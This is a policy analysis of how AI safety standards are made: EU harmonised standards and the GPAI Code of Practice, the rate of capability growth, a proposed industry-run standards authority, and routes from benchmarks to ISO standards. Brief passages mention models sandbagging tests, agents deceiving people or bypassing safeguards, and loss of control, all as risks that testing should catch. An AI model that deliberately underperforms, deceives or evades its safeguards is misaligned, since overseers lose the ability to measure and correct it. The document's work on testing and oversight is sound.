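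In October 2026 the Commission proposed stricter deadlines and a role for outside standards organisations in urgent cases, to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*). Parliament and the member states have yet to approve the plan. Even if it worked as intended, an average European standard would still take longer than ISO's slowest schedule.

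### The Code of Practice

JTC 21's standards would not have covered how to test frontier models, even if the committee had finished them on time. The Commission's request, which it revised in 2025, covers high-risk AI systems. The most advanced general-purpose models fall under a separate part of the AI Act, and their developers can follow the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard exists. Following the Code doesn't give developers the legal presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

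The Code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific about danger than either management standard. Its safety chapter names four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For evaluations, it demands more than reproducible and sound results:

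- Companies must use methods that are at least state of the art. Depending on the risk, these could include question sets, red-teaming or studies of human uplift.
- Their capability elicitation must be good enough to match what a malicious user could realistically achieve. They must also guard against a model that deliberately performs badly in tests.
- They must bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as testing the model themselves. The Code makes exceptions for a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a company that has searched for qualified evaluators without success.

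The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters for evaluations because repeating a test many times on an agent with a token budget in the millions can be expensive.

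The Code calls for the "state of the art" instead of naming tests that would soon be out of date. But a company and the EU's AI Office may disagree about what that is. They can refer to the Network's guidance on automated question sets, which offers much less on tests of agents or human uplift. The Code therefore relies on a shared understanding of good testing that evaluators are still developing.

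### How far do models move during a three-year draft?

METR's time horizon is one way to measure the mismatch. In January 2026 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later put the doubling time at about four months. The institute used a stricter version of the measure, which requires models to succeed 80% of the time rather than half.

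If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, it doubles nine times during a 36-month draft, growing by a factor of 2⁹, or 512. The table shows how much this factor depends on the assumptions.

| Time to make the standard | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
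| 18 months | about 71 times | about 23 times | about 6 times |
| 24 months | about 300 times | 64 times | about 11 times |
| 36 months | about 5,100 times | 512 times | about 35 times |

At the middle rate, if a model could do one-hour tasks when drafting began, its successor could do 512-hour tasks by publication. That is about 13 weeks of full-time work for a skilled person. Past growth makes an increase of this size plausible. METR measured a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a roughly 200-fold increase in just under three years.

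The calculation assumes that the trend will continue, which it may not. METR's current tasks can reliably measure horizons only up to 16 hours, far short of 512, and they come largely from software work. A horizon 512 times longer also doesn't make a model 512 times as dangerous. Whether a model can help a novice make a chemical weapon, for example, may depend more on the information it can provide than on the length of the tasks it can complete.

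Some parts of a standard also go out of date faster than others. A requirement to record the model version and the number of attempts would be just as useful after nine doublings, but a requirement to use a particular set of questions might be less useful by then.

One example is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set of 43, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, Epoch declared the tier saturated because its problems could no longer distinguish between the best models.

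The two scores come from different sets of problems, so they don't give an exact rate of progress, but the corrections can explain only part of the rise. If a committee had chosen the original problems for a standard in July 2025 and kept to ISO's shortest schedule, it would publish the standard in January 2027. Testers would then have to use a set with known errors, four months after the corrected problems had stopped being hard for the best model.

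### Settled and unsettled matters

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, where good practice is already well established, and write standards for processes and management rather than try to standardise the frontier. More agile organisations, such as MLCommons and the safety institutes, would handle "leading-edge" matters such as how to test the newest models. Roberts and Ziosi call these organisations "regulatory intermediaries" because they would work out the technical details of rules that others set.

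Roberts and Ziosi's argument depends on AI being harder to standardize in detail than most other products. A standard for shipping containers can specify the required dimensions and strength, which is all a manufacturer needs to build and test one. An AI standard that requires a company to "evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities" still leaves the company to find a suitable test. Roberts and Ziosi would have a standards body write the general requirement and an intermediary supply the detailed specification, which the intermediary could change quickly.

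One option is to replace the old standards bodies with newer ones, as happened when the Internet Engineering Task Force prevailed over ISO in setting internet standards. But companies had a strong commercial reason to agree on those standards, because their networks would not connect otherwise. They have less reason to write strict safety standards, which mainly protect other people. ISO's links with governments and its established certification system can provide some of the missing incentive.

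They also rejected relying on ISO's faster procedures. These give drafts less scrutiny, which makes it easier for a company to get its own preferences adopted, and the procedures would still be slower than a consortium or institute.

This argument rests on interviews about fairness in language models. Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness as an example and do not claim it is representative. But the point about consensus seems to apply to dangerous capabilities too. The Network's members have not yet agreed whether an evaluation should be based on a theory of how harm would occur, and a larger committee would probably not settle that quickly.

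The best reply is that the technical details often contain the most important decisions. Whoever chooses the test and the pass mark largely determines which models count as safe. MLCommons includes companies among its members, and a national safety institute answers to one government. If these bodies make those choices, most of the 45 countries in SC 42 will have no vote.

Standards that support European law also need to be detailed. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A vague standard would either fail this check or give companies a legal presumption of compliance for doing very little.

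Settled questions can also reopen. Researchers had developed several ways to reduce bias in systems that sort people or objects into categories. Bias then became harder to reduce in language models, because they produce text and people use them for many purposes. A standards body that waited for the subject to settle would have had to start again.

The reply is persuasive about who should have authority, but it doesn't give a committee any way to agree sooner. At the New Delhi panel, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, described a possible compromise in which process standards stay stable while the evaluations change with the models. A standard could require practices like those in the Network's guidance and refer testers to a current list of tests. Someone would need the authority to change the list, and companies that sell models should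 not make the final decision about what it includes.

ISO may also be able to move closer to the frontier than Roberts and Ziosi expect. Lee Wan Sie, a Singapore government official, told the panel that she hoped to get work on testing methods through ISO within a year.

### Should engineers decide questions of rights?

Some disagreements would remain even if standards bodies worked much faster. An American rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a hiring process as possibly discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. If software selected 50% of male applicants and 42% of female applicants, the ratio would be 84% and the software would pass. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that using a standard based on this rule would be illegal under British equality law.

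Many interviewees doubted that standards bodies were equipped for ethical questions, because their members traditionally settle disputes on technical grounds. Others thought standards bodies could give technical guidance without taking an ethical position. ISO/IEC TR 24027 does something like this by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and leaving "fairness" aside. That makes it easier for countries to agree, but an employer still has to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

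The question is harder to avoid in Europe because the AI Act protects fundamental rights and harmonised standards help determine whether a company has complied with the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the AI standards were being made. The Ombudsman announced an investigation that September in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025).

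The group points out that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and argues that the public should therefore know who writes them. It also argues that a few large companies dominate the work. It wants the standards bodies to publish their minutes and working documents, their experts' affiliations and the names of consultants' clients.

The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the Court's ruling on public access doesn't cover drafts or minutes. It added that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also defended industry's role, saying companies have the expertise and will be the main users. Strict conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups would exclude the companies that build AI systems.

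The evidence on whether industry dominates the committee is incomplete. A JTC 21 survey found that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. But the Commission has no official figures, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The survey also didn't measure how many hours each expert worked, so a minority whose employers pay them to work on standards full-time could still do most of the drafting.

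Outside groups do have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. The consumer body ANEC contributed to that standard from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that trade unions, consumer groups and children's rights campaigners attended JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. The EU helps pay for this, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, though that has to cover every product ANEC works on.

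The Commission also pointed to two safeguards: anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and Parliament or a member state can object once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal. The October 2025 measures weakened the first safeguard, because when a draft skips the final vote, its drafters will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. A disability group might point out that a draft on hiring software overlooks some applicants, and then see the Commission cite the standard with the flaw still in it.

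On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission's pending plan to speed up standards would also add transparency requirements.

Engineers are well placed to standardise how a company measures differences between groups and what records it keeps. Legislators, regulators and courts should decide which differences are unacceptable, because people can challenge their decisions and find out who made them. A harmonised standard would then give companies less legal certainty than they would like, but the alternative is to get that certainty from a committee whose members the public can't identify.

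## Would a standards body run by AI companies help?

The companies that build frontier models can set safety standards without waiting for ISO or the EU. They already have the models, testers and computing power, and they have been writing their own safety rules since 2023. In 2026, three of them began planning their own standards body.

### From separate promises to a common body

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety and common practices, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes advice and helps its members share what they know about risks. It doesn't test their models or penalise members that ignore its advice.

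Each large developer also publishes its own safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will use for a model that has them. The company sets the thresholds, judges whether its model has crossed them and can rewrite the document. The frameworks also use terms differently. OpenAI uses "Critical" for its highest level of danger, while Google DeepMind calls each of its thresholds a "critical capability level".

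Company leaders raised the idea of a common standards body at the G7 lunch in Évian on 17 June 2026. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecoms regulator, discusses the meeting in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments not to "splinter". Sam Altman of OpenAI told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

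A month later, Hassabis set out a fuller plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026) describes an organisation that would test models for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that an AI agent was deceiving people or trying to bypass its safeguards. It would update its tests every quarter. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for review 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, they could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States.

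The plan appealed to people with different aims. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio understood the case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise timetable for making them mandatory. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred the plan to direct government regulation. Both could support a voluntary first year, but they would probably disagree about whether the tests should become mandatory after that.

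### What do we know about the new authority?

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September). They said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) also reported this name in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, but noted that her outlet had not verified the story.

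A later claim that the companies formally launched the authority around the start of October remains unconfirmed, so as of early December it is best described as a plan with three known backers. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind. He intends to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

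The companies had originally wanted a federal agency to supervise the standards body. In July Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to do this. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary by 李 of The Information's story, reports that the White House drafted an executive order but dropped the effort after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. It says officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

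The same summary lists four jobs for the authority:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The planners had not decided whether the authority should also test models. The US centre already does some testing, but some planners doubted it had the resources to do enough. The planners had discussed several well-known people for senior posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the US centre and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The planners had not yet approached everyone they were considering.

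One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and politicians sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern. Standards are already among the Forum's aims, so the new authority needs to do something the Forum can't. Testing models would qualify, but its planners had not agreed on that role.

### How close is it to FINRA?

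Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses brokers and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and the plan that reporters described two months later.

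| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | By law, nearly all firms that trade securities for the public must join | Voluntary testing at first, perhaps compulsory later | Undecided |
| Rules | FINRA writes them and the SEC must approve most of them | Test methods and benchmarks, with quarterly updates | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
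| Examinations | FINRA inspects firms and monitors trading | The body tests models, with government help on national security | Undecided whether it tests models itself |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Possible loss of access to the US market once tests are compulsory | Not set out |
| Public supervisor | The SEC | A FINRA-style body that works with government agencies | None |

FINRA's power comes from the law, which bars a broker that FINRA expels from most kinds of business with the public. Even a firm that objects to the rules therefore has to remain a member and follow them. Anthropic could presumably leave the new authority over a test result it disliked and go on selling its models. The September plan relies on the industry as FINRA does, but it lacks the compulsory membership and public supervision that make FINRA a regulator.

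Adding those features would probably require an act of Congress, since Congress passed laws for self-regulation in both the securities and futures industries. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees a self-regulatory body for futures brokers, so Kahn overstates the case by calling the SEC the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies. A securities regulator would also be poorly suited to judge whether a chatbot can help make a nerve agent.

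FINRA also has critics, even though a public agency oversees it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are too low and some large firms find paying them cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, counted at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. Labelling none is hard to defend, although SLCG's clients may benefit from a harsh view of brokers.

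### What the companies could do better

The authority's main advantage is access to models. Britain's institute struggled to get models before release even after developers had promised them, whereas the authority's founders would be giving models to a body they had designed. They could also lend it the computing power to test agents repeatedly, which few governments can afford to do at scale.

They could also move faster. With quarterly updates, the authority would revise its tests six times in the 18 months that ISO's shortest schedule takes. Frequent changes would make it harder to compare a model tested in January with one tested in June, unless the testers kept some questions from one version to the next.

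An industry body's expertise may be the hardest thing for governments to match. Chris Fall, the director of the American centre, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its original choice for the post, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. A government that rules out people from frontier companies will struggle to find leaders who know how frontier models behave. An industry body could easily hire such people and pay them well.

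But testers who relied on the companies for access and money would have a reason to please them. Rivalry might help a little, since OpenAI would want Google's model to be tested strictly. All three companies would still want to avoid a test that regularly delayed everyone's releases. For that reason, Bengio also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards.

### Who would the rules favour?

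In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to his largest competitors writing them. If the standards body required tests that cost $5 million per model, Google would hardly notice the expense, but a small developer might not release its model.

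According to early reports, Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be part of the first round of assessments, so the burden would at first fall mostly on the founders. The authority would also write the benchmarks used to decide which models count as "frontier". It could burden small competitors with tests meant for the most dangerous models if it set the threshold too low, or let a capable model escape testing because its developer had not joined if it set the threshold too high. Hassabis wanted independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, which would help provided the companies could not outvote them or cut the budget after an unwelcome decision.

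European governments have their own reasons to be wary. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Mistral's chief executive attended the G7 lunch, but the French company is not one of the three planning the body. Kahn suggests that strict American standards could become the world's standards in practice, as decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often do for medicines. But a European regulator that relied on the new authority would be depending on the companies whose products it wants to control, rather than on a public body with legal duties like the FDA.

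The EU can refuse to give legal effect to standards from a company-run body, because harmonised standards have to come from recognised European organisations. The European Commission's October plan to let outside organisations write standards in urgent cases could change that. If lawmakers approve the plan, they will have to decide whether a body funded by American developers could qualify.

### Can competitors legally agree?

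The authority's founders compete for the same customers, so antitrust law restricts what they can agree on. Agreeing on how to measure a model's hacking skill is fairly safe legally, since companies in many industries share test methods. Agreeing to hold back a model is riskier, because it might delay a better product for customers.

A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI of illegally agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Amodei had said that companies would need a narrow government waiver before coordinating the pace of development. The Center suggests that the September accord, which has its signatories meet regularly to set standards, might serve as that waiver. That seems optimistic, because a voluntary accord doesn't change the law or stop a private customer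 from suing.

Public supervision would give the companies better protection from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to commission rates fixed by the exchange, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. By going ahead without a public supervisor, the companies may have made their cooperation legally riskier. They could reduce the risk by limiting the authority to test methods and reporting, but it then could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

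### Wheeler's amendment

Wheeler thinks the G7 should accept the companies' offer with two changes. He wants governments and civil society to help write the standards, with governments overseeing the process, and he wants the standards to be enforceable because he sees a voluntary standard as only a suggestion.

Wheeler points to two precedents from finance. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and a country that ignores them can end up on a blacklist that deters banks from doing business there. The Basel Committee writes capital rules for banks, and national regulators enforce them. Central bankers founded the committee in 1974, not after the 2008 crisis as Wheeler says, though they wrote the Basel III rules after that crisis. His point about enforcement still holds, because neither body can fine a bank and both rely on governments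 to act on their standards.

Something similar could work for AI. The authority would write a test, and each government would decide whether to require it and what to do about a failure. Australia may soon be able to use such tests. Its government announced plans in November for mandatory safety rules and a regulator that could impose "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet published a draft law or said which models the rules would cover.

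A weaker form of enforcement already exists. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the US Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break their public safety promises. This could deter a company from lying about having run a test, but it would do little about a company that promised only a weak test.

Wheeler's interest is broader than dangerous capabilities. He wants "behavioral standards" for how AI companies treat the businesses that depend on them, including access to computing power and connections for other developers' applications. These are reasonable subjects for competition policy, but they would involve far more interest groups. If an industry body had to settle the price of computing power before it could agree on a cyberattack test, it would lose much of the speed that made it attractive. It would be better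 to apply his two changes to safety testing first.

### Feeding ISO and the Network

Incident reporting is probably the best place for the authority to start with ISO. A form for describing what an AI agent did, when the company noticed and how it responded would not need updating every quarter. If three rival companies used the same form for a year, they could give ISO's drafters evidence that it worked. A national delegation would still have to propose the form to ISO. The authority could also seek a formal liaison with SC 42, as MLCommons has done. This would let the authority contribute to drafts but not vote on them.

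The tests themselves would be more useful to the Network. Its July guidance left out agents and safeguards, both of which Hassabis wanted the new body to examine. The authority could give its agent tests to the British and Singaporean institutes, which would run them separately on the same version of a model and compare the results task by task. For this to work, the companies would have to share transcripts and settings that they may regard as trade secrets, and let the institutes publish any disagreement.

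The authority could also adopt the Network's existing guidance as its minimum for automated tests. Evaluators from ten members have already agreed on it, so the companies would save time, and foreign governments would have less reason to regard the method as an American product. The companies could do this before the authority has a launch date or a chief executive, and without an act of Congress.

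## How could a benchmark become part of a standard?

A safety test has limited value if only its authors use it. Including it in a standard would give testers in many countries the same method, but a benchmark's questions go out of date long before ISO can replace them. A workable compromise is to standardise how testers run and report a test, and to keep the questions in a separate register that a smaller body can update. Parts of this route already exist, and Singapore has taken a method for testing chatbots to ISO.

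### From a test to a rule

| Step | Document that passes on | Who must accept it | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers define and validate a test | A specification, with evidence that the test measures the intended skill or danger | Subject experts and other researchers | Many public benchmarks, and a few built with governments, such as DualChem |
| Institutes repeat it | A report with both sets of results for each question | At least two institutes working separately | Reports on joint tests, mostly run by the lead institute |
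| The Network agrees a protocol | Shared rules for running, marking and reporting the test | Its ten members | The July 2026 guidance on automated tests |
| A standards body adopts the method | A proposal, then a draft standard | National standards bodies, by vote | ISO/IEC 42119, a partly finished series on testing AI |
| Regulators or buyers refer to it | A law, a purchasing contract or an accreditation rule | Legislators, agencies or customers | Singapore's accreditation of testing firms, based on its own guidance |

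Suppose researchers write a benchmark that tests whether a model can break into a company's network. Their specification should define the skill, explain how the tasks relate to real attacks and report how people do on the same tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends human results as a comparison, because without them it is hard to know whether a score of 10% is strong or weak. The Network also describes preregistration as good practice, which means testers write down their planned experiments and draft their report before they start work on the model. This makes it harder to change the method to suit the result.

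An institute that did not help write the benchmark should then run it using only the specification. If its staff have to ask the benchmark's creators which tools the model may use, the specification is incomplete.

Once separate institutes get similar results, the Network's members can agree on a protocol, but they need a national standards body to propose it to ISO. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, an institute can advise that body and may get one of its experts nominated to the working group.

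Even after ISO adopts a method, nobody has to use it. A law could require it, but a buyer can ask for it sooner. For example, a health ministry choosing a chatbot could ask each supplier for a test report that follows the standard and compare the reports, without first setting a national pass mark.

### Fix the method and replace the questions

ISO typically revises a standard every five years. The FrontierMath Tier 4 problems stayed useful for about 14 months, so a standard that printed them would have been useless for most of the time between revisions.

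Some parts of a benchmark last longer than others. Rebecca Weiss, who runs MLCommons, told the New Delhi standards panel that a benchmark needs a taxonomy, a dataset and an evaluator, according to Digital Watch. The taxonomy lists what to test, such as types of cyberattack, and may need few changes over several years. The dataset contains the tasks, which can leak or become too easy within months. The evaluator marks the answers. It is often a language model, which its developer may withdraw.

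The standard could therefore specify how to define a skill, how to write and check questions, when to retire them, and how to compare an automatic judge with human markers. It could also require testers to report listed settings and the uncertainty of each score. The register would hold the current questions, the version of the judge, any known faults, and reference scores for people and earlier models.

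Testers would need to know which version of the questions produced a score. The Network recommends numbering tests the way programmers number software, such as "v1.0.0". The first number changes for significant design changes, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for error corrections. A register could use the same system. Scores from versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 would usually be comparable, but readers would need to be careful when comparing scores from version 2 with scores from version 3.

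NIST already runs a programme that could develop into a register. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes AITE, which is voluntary and tests models on data their developers have not seen. Anyone can submit a model that meets the technical requirements. NIST planned to begin with a few models and tasks, then add datasets and methods later. It warned against reading too much into the first results because they would cover so few tasks.

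If a law refers to a standard and the standard refers to the register, whoever keeps the register can change which models pass without a vote by legislators or national standards bodies. The standard should limit this power by requiring notice of changes, published reasons and a period in which testers may still use the old version. More than one accredited tester also needs access to the secret questions, because otherwise nobody could check the keeper's results.

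### What is lost when the test changes

Suppose a model scores 70% on the 2026 questions and its successor scores 60% on the 2027 questions. The successor may be worse, or the new questions may be harder. To find out, testers can run the older model on the new questions. If it scores 50%, the successor is ten points better on the same test, even though the published score fell. This check works only while the older model is available, so the benchmark's keeper would need developers to preserve access to some models after withdrawing them from sale.

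The keeper could instead keep some old questions in the new set. If it kept 50, a score near 50% on them would have a standard error of about seven percentage points, so small improvements would be hard to detect. Developers are also more likely to have trained on those questions the longer they stay in use.

A statistical method described in NIST's report AI 800-3 can help with part of the problem. It uses generalised linear mixed models, which can allow for differences in difficulty between questions and for differences between AI models. NIST tried it on results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Exam boards use related methods to compare candidates who sat different papers, but the papers need some candidates or questions in common. AI testers would likewise need some models or questions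 in common across their tests.

Changing a test also affects legal thresholds based on it. If a government restricts models that score above 50%, making the questions harder will exempt some models even though nobody decided to relax the rule. The government could instead tie the threshold to people's results, such as the average score of trained security staff on the same questions, but it would then have to pay for a new human study whenever the questions changed substantially. Paying for these studies would still be better than keeping a fixed threshold on questions that models have memorised.

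### Three models for the institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* was an early attempt to decide which countries should write which standards. It compared three groups of countries on whether each could keep up with AI, whether enough countries and interests would trust the result, and whether its members knew enough to write requirements that an assessor could check. The ratings were based on judgement because none of the three arrangements was in full operation in 2024.

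| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A globally inclusive group, working through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Methods for interpretability, the study of how a model produces its output |

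The paper recommended using all three, with the institutes taking part in each to keep the work consistent. It also suggested that, in the right circumstances, the institutes could act as standards bodies themselves.

#### The Seoul signatories

The Network is now the closest match to this group. It includes all 11 signatories except Germany and Italy, plus Kenya. Its members finished the July guidance within months, which supports the high rating for speed. But the drafters had also expected like-minded countries to agree on safety thresholds, and the Network is still far from doing so.

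The signatories were assumed to share enough values to agree on acceptable risk. Members with different powers and aims can still agree on test methods, but their differences make common thresholds much less likely than they seemed in 2024.

#### The United States and China

The drafters hoped that preparations for the February 2025 Paris summit might bring American and Chinese institutes together to write standards. They suggested incident plans as a subject that could build trust. China had no official safety institute, but it had comparable organisations, including a state research academy that was already drafting domestic AI standards.

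The Paris summit produced no joint standards programme between the institutes. China remains outside the Network, but the two countries still meet in SC 42. Both were due at its April 2026 meeting in Singapore, where the agenda included a new method for testing AI. ISO is therefore doing some of the work on test methods that the drafters had in mind for a smaller group.

#### The globally inclusive group

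SC 42 has grown from 39 participating countries in August 2024 to 45. According to the paper, it would be best at terminology and at standards that let systems connect, but its members lacked deep knowledge of AI and the institutes had hardly taken part.

Singapore has since given SC 42 a testing method that draws on the institutes' experience, the kind of subject the paper had described as better suited to the Seoul signatories. This suggests that a small group can develop a method and a large one can adopt it later, as the paper proposed for standards written by the signatories, though it doesn't show that ISO has become fast. The three groups are more useful as stages of one process than as separate places to write standards.

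### NIST's drafts

NIST prepares the "zero drafts" for standards bodies through its consortium and also publishes guidance under its own name. It released the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

The draft is for technical staff at organisations that build, use or independently test AI. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Its advice on analysis and reporting fills a gap in the Network's guidance, which does not cover how to interpret results. NIST expects to publish voluntary guidelines on other kinds of evaluation later.

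NIST said that the Network's February consensus reflected the centre's own work, including this draft. The draft also became the basis of the Network's July guidance. The Network published that guidance almost four months after the comment period ended, but still linked to the initial draft.

In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University told NIST that accuracy is necessary but not enough, and urged it to give more attention to reliability. NIST might still make this sort of change. Suppose two models each average 80% on 100 questions over many attempts. One always solves the same 80, while the other solves each question in about four attempts out of five. The first is easier to use safely because its owner can learn where it fails. A reporting standard should require results from repeated attempts on each question, so that readers can see this difference.

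NIST is also encouraging organisations to design their own tests. In August 2026, NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft, NIST AI 200-2. The draft describes a four-stage method for building an assessment from several "events", each producing data on something the organisation wants to measure. NIST calls the result a "TEVV-Athlon" (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all" tests.

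A hospital and a bank have good reasons to test different things, but if every organisation builds its own assessment, their scores will be hard to compare. With a shared standard for reporting, others could still see what each organisation tested and how, but a buyer could not rank a model tested by the hospital against one tested by the bank.

NIST's drafts would have to go through the same process as anyone else's to become international standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation that represents the United States in ISO, could propose them.

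### ISO's series on testing AI

ISO and IEC are developing the 42119 series through SC 42, which is working with an older committee on software engineering. Four parts of the series deal directly with how to test AI.

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Close to publication, but the date is uncertain |
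| 7 | Red-teaming | Approved project, still in early drafting in August 2026 |
| 8 | Quality and safety tests for generative AI that takes in and produces text | Approved project, still in early drafting in June 2026 |

ISO (2025) describes Part 2 as a guide to applying its existing software-testing standards to AI, with tests chosen according to the risks. Part 2 costs 159 Swiss francs, whereas the Network's guidance is free. Part 3 covers methods such as simulation and formal proof. ISO (2025) listed Part 3 as in the final stage of production, but ISO (2026) also lists a second version of the draft, so it may have gone back for another vote.

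MLCommons says that Part 2 and one other part of the series now refer to its benchmarks. This is a useful link between MLCommons and ISO, but a small step, because a standard can mention a benchmark as an example without requiring anyone to run it. Part 2 is also too general to depend on one set of questions. For safety testing, requiring people to use a suitable benchmark and justify their choice would have more effect than mentioning a particular product.

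The ITU, which held the benchmarking workshop in July, is another possible route. Governments are members, so a method adopted there could reach countries outside the Network. But the 2024 paper on the institutes repeats criticism that the ITU's procedures are not rigorous enough and that several important participants, including some large American companies, have dropped out. ISO is the better choice for now because a test method needs the cooperation of the companies that control the models.

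### A Singaporean method on its way to ISO

In Part 8 of the ISO series, a national testing method has come far towards becoming part of an international standard, but it may have to drop much of its content.

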